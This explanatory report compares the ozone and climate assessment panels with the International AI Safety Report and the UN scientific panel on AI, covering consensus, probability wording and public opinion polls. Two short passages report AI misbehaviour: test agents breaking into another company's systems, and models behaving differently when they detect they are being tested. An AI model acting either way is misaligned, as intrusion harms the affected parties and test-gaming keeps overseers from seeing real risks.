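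In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, but still failed at some tasks that look simple. Criminals were using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody had good data on how often. Evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks was growing. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts were voluntary.

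The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second dropped these subjects to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a UN body was about to cover the wider field.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow no more than two members from any one country or employer, and they exclude military AI from the panel's scope. The Assembly voted to appoint the members for three years from 12 February 2026, as Minkara of the UN's Washington office reports. Two members are from the United States and two are from China. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa,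 a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It describes the report as a "broad consensus" and says members do not have to endorse every point. The report covers much more than the Safety Report, including schools, farming, children's rights and the thousands of languages in which AI works badly. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also states that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

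The panel can also issue short briefs between annual reports. It published the first on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. An assessment within months of an event would be impossible under IPCC rules. The drawback, according to Oweke, is that briefs get less scientific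 scrutiny than annual reports.

The two AI bodies are less independent of each other than they may appear. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four more of the panel's 40 members have written for, advised or reviewed the Safety Report, and the panel's preliminary report cites it repeatedly. A second panel's agreement is strong evidence only if that panel might well have reached a different conclusion, so people who distrust the Safety Report have little reason to be persuaded by the UN panel's report.

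### Speaking with one voice

One argument for experts giving a single answer is that a minister who hears conflicting opinions from equally qualified scientists cannot easily tell who is right and may choose the convenient one. A joint statement also makes it harder for an industry to present a few dissenters as half the profession. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe that tactic in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), their history of campaigns to sustain doubt about tobacco, acid rain, ozone and global warming.

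Yet Oreskes is also a leading critic of the search for consensus. For *Discerning Experts* (2019), Michael Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues studied how scientists had assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that panel members feel pressure to present a united view, and argue that this can lead panels to understate a risk. Three of them gave an example in *Scientific American* the same year. If most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could reach 100, the panel reports 1 to 10 because that is the range everybody accepts as possible.

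With rare disasters, it matters a great deal which dissenters a panel leaves out. Suppose eight of ten members put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other two put it at 20%:

*average = (8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 4.8%*

Most of this average comes from the two dissenters, so a report that gives only the majority's 1% leaves most of it out. If the dissenters had said 0.01% instead, the average would be about 0.8%, and omitting them would hardly matter. A simple average isn't always the best way to combine opinions, since the dissenters may be wrong, but a reader who sees only "1%" doesn't know that two members thought the risk was higher.

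The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by more than three metres, and much of it rests on rock below sea level, which may make it unstable. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100 and thought a major contribution from West Antarctica very unlikely this century. The following year, the Larsen B ice shelf, on the nearby Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing models could not represent this well. The IPCC recognised the problem in its 2007 report but could not agree on an estimate of the effect, so its published range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out any future acceleration of the ice.

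The summary explained the omission and warned that the sea might rise further. Still, the upper end of the headline range fell from 88 to 59 centimetres just as glaciologists were becoming more worried. Part of the drop came from other changes in method.

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues think the desire for agreement was a large part of why the IPCC published a headline range that left out the most worrying possibility. A defender of the IPCC could answer that it must rely on published research, that no adequate model existed, and that giving no number was more honest than inventing one. Both explanations probably have some truth, but neither required the IPCC to publish such a range. In 2021 it used a better format, giving a likely range of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions and saying separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

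The evidence for a general tendency to understate is weaker. Three case studies cannot establish how often it happens, and the IPCC has also erred in the other direction. One chapter of a 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew this claim, which was far too early, in 2010. The ozone hole is a poor example of a panel leaving out its dissenters, because no model had predicted it. To avoid understatement, a panel can publish the minority's estimate with the reasons for it. But it then has to decide which minority views to include, and industry-funded doubters will also ask for theirs to be published.

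The AI assessments report disagreement more openly. The first *International AI Safety Report* states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition says that progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This avoids overstating agreement, but the range is so wide that optimists and pessimists can each find their own view in the report.

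It is easier to agree on what to study. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They sorted the work into three areas: measuring the risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release. The organisers looked for research that even rival companies and countries would gain from sharing. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the Singapore Consensus concerns research and sets no limits.

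Consensus can also affect how a panel defines its subject. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality has become political because governments may copy the definition into law.

### Why AI is harder to assess

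Evidence about AI can be out of date before it is published. Work on the first Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published the next month, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, which beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note saying that one of these results was a breakthrough he had thought out of reach until recently. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

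Model versions also come out much faster than assessments. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). If the company used every number in between, it released a new version about every two months. At that rate, six versions would appear between yearly reports and around 40 in one IPCC cycle.

Version numbers are a crude measure because some releases change little. The UN panel cites a study that uses a better one, the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

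*doublings per cycle = months between editions ÷ months per doubling*

| Assessment | Months between editions | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone panel | 48 | 7 to 12 |
| IPCC | 72 to 84 | 10 to 21 |
| International AI Safety Report | about 12 | 1.7 to 3 |
| UN panel (July 2026 to May 2027) | 10 | 1.4 to 2.5 |

Three doublings make the tasks eight times as long, so even a yearly report can describe systems far weaker than those its readers are using. The first two rows show what would happen if someone assessed AI on an ozone or climate timetable, and they assume a constant pace, which nobody can guarantee for seven years. AI systems change between reports, whereas the greenhouse effect works the same way at the end of an IPCC cycle as at the start, so new climate research mostly adds to what earlier reports said.

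A second difficulty is that private companies own most of the evidence. In 2025 they produced 91% of notable AI models. The UN panel points out that companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Chemical firms also knew more about their products than regulators did, but any well-equipped laboratory could measure chlorine in the air. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the panel criticises developers' self-assessment and then relies on the same evidence without explaining how it corrects for its flaws. It also objects that the panel states no method behind its emphasis on catastrophic risk over present harms. Both objections seem fair, though the panel had few other sources, because it had three months to write and no power to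 demand data.

Tests are also becoming less informative. Models may have memorised the answers from their training data, and on many standard tests the leading models all score close to 100%. Models also increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, a problem with no equivalent in atmospheric chemistry. A model could therefore pass a safety test and still be dangerous in use. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the Safety Report found that tests before release do not always predict what happens afterwards.

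Finally, experts disagree on some basic facts. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. A Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN panel suggests that different institutions may explain the contrast, but says research does not yet support a clear conclusion about the labour market. It is similarly unsure how far AI has raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Ozone scientists had a rough figure for the eventual loss by 1976 and could argue about its size, but assessors have no comparable figure for several of the gravest AI risks.

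### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Both critics and supporters soon called the UN's AI panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) also notes that people often compare the panel with the IPCC. Supporters hope that a body with members from every region would give all governments the same facts to negotiate from. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said in Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) that scientists worked together across borders even during the Cold War.

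The main objection to relying on a single body is that it cannot do everything people want from it. After a meeting of AI and international relations experts, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) concluded that governments will trust an assessment only if many groups have taken part, but that each added group makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. It also thought AI's effects were harder to measure than those of climate change and more tied up with rivalry between countries. These problems favour several reports, such as a quick one by independent experts and a slower one by a body with worldwide membership.

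Proposals differ most on the role of governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council be allowed to review the annual report and add footnotes. This would let governments record their objections without delaying publication or rewriting the experts' text. Oweke recalls that in the UN negotiations, developing countries wanted some government guidance of the panel, while rich countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. Nearly everyone wanted to keep out the influence of big technology companies, but four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a big technology company in the United States.

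The UN panel has the IPCC's worldwide reach but not its approval procedure. Line-by-line approval by 193 countries would have made it impossible to produce a report in three months, and it would have let the countries with the largest AI industries remove passages they disliked. Without that approval, no government has committed itself to the findings, and any government can ignore the report with few consequences. The General Assembly can reconsider the arrangement in 2027, when it reviews the wider UN agreement on digital technology that led to the panel.

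## How readers interpret the probability words in assessments

IPCC authors and government delegates choose words such as "likely" carefully because each one stands for a fixed range of probability. Most readers don't know these ranges. In experiments, they usually take the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, so even readers who fully trust a panel can misunderstand how probable it considers an outcome.

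### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors state how probable an outcome is in calibrated language, which means words with set numerical ranges. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave these:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
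| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use "extremely likely" (at least 95%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (at most 5%).

The probability ranges overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Many readers probably assume that "likely" stops at about 90%, because in ordinary speech people don't call something likely if they think it is very likely. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% matters little.

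A separate scale describes confidence, meaning how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement both raise the level, but there is no formula, so two teams could give the same pair of ratings different levels.

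Confidence is separate from probability. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The same person may also say 50% when asked whether an unfamiliar bridge will need repairs this year, but only because they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow "about as likely as not" for cases like the coin but forbid it for cases like the bridge, where authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement.

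Readers can easily confuse the confidence scale with the likelihood scale. "Low confidence" means that scientists know too little to judge, but it sounds as if they think an event is improbable. In 2021 the IPCC said that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100, and attached "low confidence" to that outcome. Authors may also leave out the confidence level when it is high, so "likely" on its own implies good evidence, but only readers who know the rules will notice. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

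Much depends on the probability words in one sentence of the IPCC's 2007 report. The report called it "very likely" that average Northern Hemisphere temperatures during the second half of the 20th century were higher than in any other half-century of the previous 500 years, and "likely" that they were the highest in at least 1,300 years.

- "Very likely" commits the authors to a probability of at least 90% for the first claim. They accept a chance of up to 10% that some other half-century in the last 500 years was as warm.
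- "Likely" commits them to at least 66% for the second claim, so they accept a chance of up to about one in three that it is wrong.

The second claim can't be more probable than the first, because a record for 1,300 years is also a record for 500. Suppose the first has a probability of 95% and the second 75%. The 20-point difference is the chance that the record holds for 500 years but not for 1,300, because some half-century in the Middle Ages was as warm. A reader who takes both words to mean "probably" will miss how much less certain the record is for the earlier centuries.

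### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students, to read the temperature sentence and 12 others. For each sentence, people moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each probability word. The table gives the median answers.

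| Term | Official range in 2007 | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the median reader gave "very unlikely" the same 33% as "unlikely", more than three times the official maximum. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Among those who saw no definitions, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" entirely within the official one, and access to the definitions raised this to 6%. This test is strict, since an answer of "85% to 95%" fails it. People's best estimates alone fell outside the official range 53% of the time without printed numbers and 41% with them.

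Budescu and colleagues had reworded four sentences to get enough uses of "unlikely". Some of these contained double negatives that might have confused people, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

The largest test came five years later. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people gave estimates for eight IPCC sentences. One group had the sentences and the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other had the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gave the share of estimates that fell inside the official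 range:

| Term | Words with a separate table | Words with numbers beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

Most people read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Printing the numerical ranges alongside the words roughly doubled the number of correct answers for the two most extreme terms and made interpretations more similar across languages. Adding the ranges takes little effort, but most people still gave answers outside them.

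Answers may shift towards 50% partly because of the scale. Someone who guesses carelessly at a "very likely" event can be 40 points too low but at most 10 points too high, so careless answers lower the average. This can't easily explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely", though, since half the answers were at least that high. Context seems to matter too. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), averages from older studies put "very likely" at 85% and "very unlikely" at 12%, close to the official meanings. Many of those studies tested the words without any context, so people may understand "very unlikely" fairly well on its own but less well in a sentence about the climate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. That would raise readings of "very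 unlikely" for a climate disaster but not lower readings of "very likely", so no single explanation fits both ends of the scale.

People's own opinions also affect their answers, although the results conflict. In the Illinois experiment, attitudes to climate change had no consistent effect. When the same researchers tested a sample of the American public in 2012, people's readings varied with their ideology and their existing beliefs about the climate. The later result deserves more weight, because volunteers from one university community probably differ less in their politics than Americans as a whole. In the 2012 study, printed numbers helped people of every ideology.

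Misreading also complicates the test for hardening, which measures whether people's answers still respond to evidence. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 70% chance that heat waves will become more frequent. She reads that this is "very likely", takes the phrase to mean 70%, and keeps her estimate at 70%. A researcher would record that the assessment had not changed her estimate. But she trusts the panel, and would have raised it above 90% if she had understood the phrase.

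### Changing the definitions

If readers will not learn the IPCC's definitions of probability terms, the IPCC could redefine the terms to match how readers already use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) set the boundaries between terms based on how Americans interpreted them, then tested the new ranges on Australians and Britons. About 40% of the Australian and British readers' estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

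Some of this gain is automatic, because Budescu considers the official ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" much too narrow, and readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within wider ones. But a wider "very likely" is also less informative, and changing the definitions would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. Budescu's other proposal avoids both problems by having authors print a range every time and narrow it where the evidence allows, for example "likely (65–75%)".

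Narrower ranges would help even people who know the official scale by heart. Suppose an assessment finds it "unlikely" that a flood will top a town's harbour wall by 2050. A higher wall would cost £10 million and prevent £50 million of damage if the flood came. Building it pays, on average, when

*probability of the flood > 10 ÷ 50 = 20%*

One councillor takes "unlikely" to mean 8%, calculates an expected damage of £4 million and votes against the wall. Another takes it to mean 30%, calculates £15 million and votes for it. Both readings fit the official range of 0% to 33%. If the assessment had read "unlikely (5–15%)", both would have voted against the wall, since even at 15% the expected damage is only £7.5 million.

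### Negative wording

All the IPCC's terms for low probabilities are negative, such as "unlikely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared them with positive phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first two experiments, readers interpreted both kinds of phrase as similar probabilities, between 15% and 24% on average, but drew very different conclusions from them. When people had to choose a reason to complete "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", more than 90% picked a reason against a flood, such as distance from the river. With "there is a small possibility", about 80% picked a reason for one.

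Negative words also made scientists seem divided. In the fifth experiment, 802 British adults read one of four versions of an IPCC projection and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 62 |
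| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 |

Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone, so the word hints at a dispute. Readers also associate the word with outlandish outcomes. When people had to name an "unlikely" rise in sea level from a graph, 60% chose a value that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility".

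The effect has limits. The four wordings in the table left people equally concerned about climate change. In another experiment, with about 870 people, negative wording lowered perceived agreement on warming under low emissions but had no significant effect under high emissions. The participants were British members of the public, and officials who read assessments as part of their job may react differently. Negative words are still appropriate for telling readers that they can set an idea aside, such as the claim that the current warming is natural.

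### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some researchers fear that admitting uncertainty makes experts look incompetent, while others expect it to make them look honest. Experiments support both views, largely because different experiments test different ways of admitting uncertainty.

Løhre and colleagues (2019) found that people thought climate scientists were less certain when the scientists gave a wide range than when they gave a narrow one, although a wide range is more likely to contain the true value. But Steijaert and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted scientists more when they acknowledged uncertainty, because they seemed less biased. Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about the drawbacks of a COVID-19 vaccine raised trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccine.

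Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction by scientists about sea-level rise. People who saw a best case and a worst case trusted the scientists more and accepted the message more readily than people who saw a single estimate. This advantage disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

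Gustafson and Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that reporting error ranges and probabilities mostly had positive effects or none, while reporting disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects.

This seems to favour a panel that presents a unanimous view, but *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) gives a counterargument. If a panel's authority rests on unanimity, its opponents need only find one credible dissenter to undermine it. A dissenter does less damage to a panel that publishes minority views, and publishing them shows that the panel gave everyone a fair hearing. IPCC rules allow minority reports on the summaries, but members rarely use them. The experiments can't settle this question, because they mostly measure reactions to a single message. They don't show what happens to trust when the public later discovers that a panel concealed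 a disagreement.

### How the International AI Safety Report expresses uncertainty

The AI report's contributors have stated their disagreements openly since the interim edition of May 2024. That edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described a debate among researchers about how likely the gravest scenarios were. Some experts thought a slowdown in progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". The report attributed these disagreements to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those steps would work. A section at the end recorded "differing views". The conclusion of the first full *International AI Safety Report* called the future of the technology "remarkably uncertain".

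The introductory pages of the 2026 edition explain its scope and review process but do not define any probability words. Bengio and colleagues use "likely" in its everyday sense, for example when they write that under 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" use AI. For severe risks and future progress, they mostly use words such as "could" and "plausible", which do not show whether one outcome is more probable than another. They added scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make the possible futures more specific.

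The IPCC's own rules would support much of this caution, since under them authors should not give a probability, or even a confidence level, for something that scientists understand poorly. But the rules also include ratings of evidence and agreement, which would suit AI well. A panel might rate the finding that criminals use AI for scams as "robust evidence, high agreement", and a date by which people might lose control of AI as "limited evidence, low agreement". Readers could then see which findings experts dispute.

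"Possible" is a particularly poor guide to probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review of 20 studies in which some people took it to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%, with an average of about 37%. "Could" and "plausible" have similar meanings and may well divide readers in the same way. If an assessment said that an AI system "could" escape human control, one minister might think of 2% and another of 50%, and the wording would allow both readings.

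Chatbots that summarise assessments may add a further distortion. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 AI models to turn 11 probability words into numbers. The models ranked the words much as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51% and gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people do. The researchers tested the words without context, so a chatbot given an IPCC report might do better, especially if it uses the official definitions.

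The AI report's wording poses two risks to trust. Its contributors report disagreement, which tends to lower trust, and they put few numerical limits on what could happen. In Howe's experiment, that sort of uncertainty removed the benefit of openness. No experiment described here used the AI report itself, and most tested ordinary people on climate science, so its effect on ministers and officials is a guess. Hiding the disagreement would still be a mistake, because it is real.

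A better option would be to show the range of disagreement by printing the minority's figure beside the majority's. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. An AI panel could start by collecting estimates this way, then publish the spread. The numbers would be opinions rather than measurements, and some readers would give them too much weight, but a minister would at least know whether "could" meant 1% or 20%.

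## Whether IPCC reports changed public belief

Most Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect before the IPCC published anything. In a 1981 survey, 38% of adults said they had heard or read about it, according to the American Institute of Physics. The share was 39% in 1986 and 58% in September 1988, after a summer of heat and drought. The IPCC first met that November and published its first assessment in 1990. Because most people already knew of the problem, any effect of its reports would have to appear in what people believed about it or how much they worried.

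### Six reports beside the polls

Since May 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about global warming. The table shows the share who worried "a great deal" around the time of each of the IPCC's six assessments. Each assessment comes out in several volumes over a year or more, so the table uses the last poll before the first volume and the first poll after it. The figures up to 2007 come from Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007).

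| Assessment | IPCC's view of human influence on warming | Poll before | Poll after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Too early to be sure | 30% (April 1990) | 35% (April 1991) |
| 1995 | "Discernible" | 35% (April 1991) | 24% (October 1997) |
| 2001 | "Likely" the main cause | 40% (April 2000) | 33% (March 2001) |
| 2007 | "Very likely" the main cause | 36% (March 2006) | 41% (March 2007) |
| 2013–14 | "Extremely likely" the main cause | typically low to mid-30s | typically low to mid-30s |
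| 2021–23 | Established fact | 40% or more | 40% or more |

The IPCC became steadily more certain, but public worry did not rise consistently. Worry rose five points after two of the assessments, fell after two others, and showed no clear change around the last two. The comparison for 1995 is weak because Gallup did not ask the question for more than six years. The fall in 2001 probably had a political cause. Gallup attributed it largely to Republicans, who became less worried after George W. Bush, a sceptic, took office.

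The 2007 assessment came out when public worry was already rising. The share who worried a great deal rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007, five weeks after the first volume came out, but ten of those fifteen points came before March 2006. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in 2006 and won an Academy Award two weeks before Gallup's March 2007 interviews. By 2010 the share had dropped back to 28%, as The Journalist's Resource points out. Gallup suggests that the recession, some well-publicised attacks on the science and "Climategate", a controversy over emails stolen from climate scientists in 2009, may have dampened concern. If the 2007 assessment made people more worried, other influences had outweighed it within three years.

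Beliefs about the cause of warming moved less. In both 2003 and 2007, 61% of Americans blamed human activities. The figure then dipped before reaching 64% in 2026. Over the same period the IPCC went from calling human influence the "likely" main cause to stating it as a fact.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that they understood global warming very or fairly well rose from 53% in 1992 to 76% in 2007. Worry increased much less, with 35% worrying a great deal in 1991 and 41% in 2007. The share who thought the effects had already begun rose from 48% in 1997 to 59% in 2007, but was only 61% in 2026. Gallup also found that the share who expected global warming to threaten their own way of life rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026.

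By contrast, a different survey series shows American belief in global warming falling since 2021. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind, September 2021* (2021) reported that 76% of Americans thought global warming was happening, a month after the first volume of the sixth assessment. By April 2026, three years after the last volume, the figure was 68%. The share who were very or extremely sure fell from 57% to 49%. Leiserowitz and colleagues also found that the share who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month had fallen 18 points from its high.

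Worldwide polling began much later. Since 2019, interviewers for the World Risk Poll have asked people whether climate change is a threat to their country over the next 20 years. The latest round covered more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Alone together*, 2026).

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious threat | 41% | 41% | 39% | 40% |
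| Somewhat serious threat | 28% | 26% | 33% | 35% |
| Total | 69% | 67% | 72% | 75% |

The total is the highest so far, but the share who see a very serious threat has not grown. Most of the increase came from people who used to have no opinion, as "don't know" answers fell from 18% to 11% between 2019 and 2025. Much of the change came from China, where the pollsters switched to online interviews in 2023, so some of it may be due to the new method. In high-income countries, the share who saw a very serious threat fell below half for the first time in 2025, to 49%. The Reuters Institute surveyed eight countries in November 2024 and called the lack of change in people's views "climate perception inertia".

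People also misjudge one another's views. In high-income countries, 49% consider climate change a very serious threat, but only 20% think most of their compatriots agree. In the United States, the gap is at least 40 percentage points. Many people in a society can therefore agree about a danger without knowing it, which matters if the aim is a shared understanding.

### The smallest change two polls can detect

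The polls around each assessment could have missed a real effect, because a poll of about 1,000 people is a blunt instrument. Suppose that a pollster interviews 1,000 people before a release and a different 1,000 after it, and that about half accept the finding. The smallest difference that would count as more than chance, by the usual 95% standard, is

*1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.044*

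or 4.4 percentage points. Even a real change of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, since sampling error is as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it. To catch a change four times out of five, the researcher has to replace 1.96 with 2.8, which gives 6.3 points.

| People in each poll | Smallest difference that counts | Real change caught four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
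| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,200 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

These figures assume simple random samples. Pollsters usually weight responses to match the population, which makes the thresholds somewhat higher. The five-point rises after the 1990 and 2007 assessments are only just statistically significant. If a report persuaded 2% of the public, the change would be too small to detect in any of Gallup's comparisons.

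A difference that passes the test may still have nothing to do with a report. When Gallup asked its question twice in 1999, the share who worried a great deal rose from 28% in mid-March to 34% in mid-April. No new assessment came out between the two polls. If one had, people would probably have attributed the rise to it.

People's views can also become more settled without average opinion changing, and ordinary polls do not measure this. In 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty by telling Americans about the scientific consensus. In a study published by Resources for the Future, researchers surveyed the public before and after the debate that followed. People gave their opinion of global warming faster in the later interviews, a sign that they had thought about it more and that their views had become more settled.

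### The release of August 2021, week by week

More frequent polls help separate a report's effect from the effects of other events that year. When the IPCC published the first volume of its sixth assessment on 9 August 2021, the polling company Morning Consult was already interviewing about 2,200 Americans a week. Its *Summer of Disaster Has Barely Moved the Needle on U.S. Climate Concern* (2021) reports that the share who were "very concerned" about climate change had stayed between 38% and 42% since late May, despite heat waves, floods and wildfires.

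Morning Consult's *As Biden Heads to COP26, 41% of U.S. Adults Are 'Very Concerned'* (2021) reported that the share of U.S. adults who were very concerned about climate change peaked at 46% in the days after the IPCC report's release, and peaked again around 11 September, after Hurricane Ida. By late October it was 41%, back within its early-summer range.

A rise from 42% to 46% is larger than the three-point change needed for statistical significance in polls of this size. It probably exaggerates the effect a little, because 46% was the highest of about twenty weekly results and the highest is likely to be partly luck. The timing fits the report's release, though the fires and floods were also in the news. So this is fairly good evidence that a major IPCC release can raise concern by a few points, and that the increase can disappear within eleven weeks.

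One reason for the small effect is that the news reached few people in any depth. In another Morning Consult poll, on 11–15 August, 13% of adults had heard "a lot" about the report, 36% had heard "some", and half had heard little or nothing. The results appear in VlogB's *Sobering Findings From IPCCs Landmark Climate Report Leave Public Worried About Impacts*, a copy of the company's article. A report can directly change the minds only of people it reaches:

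*national change = share reached × average change among those reached*

If the four-point rise came entirely from the 49% who had heard at least some of the news, concern among them rose by about 8 points. If it came only from those who had heard a lot, concern among them rose by about 31 points, which is hard to believe. Even if a report raised concern by 30 points among the 13% who had paid attention, the national figure would rise by less than four points, which is too small a change for two polls of 1,000 people to detect.

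Attention varies a great deal from one report to the next. Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018* compared how often people liked, shared or commented on news stories about three IPCC reports in the first three days:

| Report | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C (2018) | 1,760,000 |
| Climate change and land (2019) | 286,000 |
| Sixth assessment, first volume (2021) | 985,000 |

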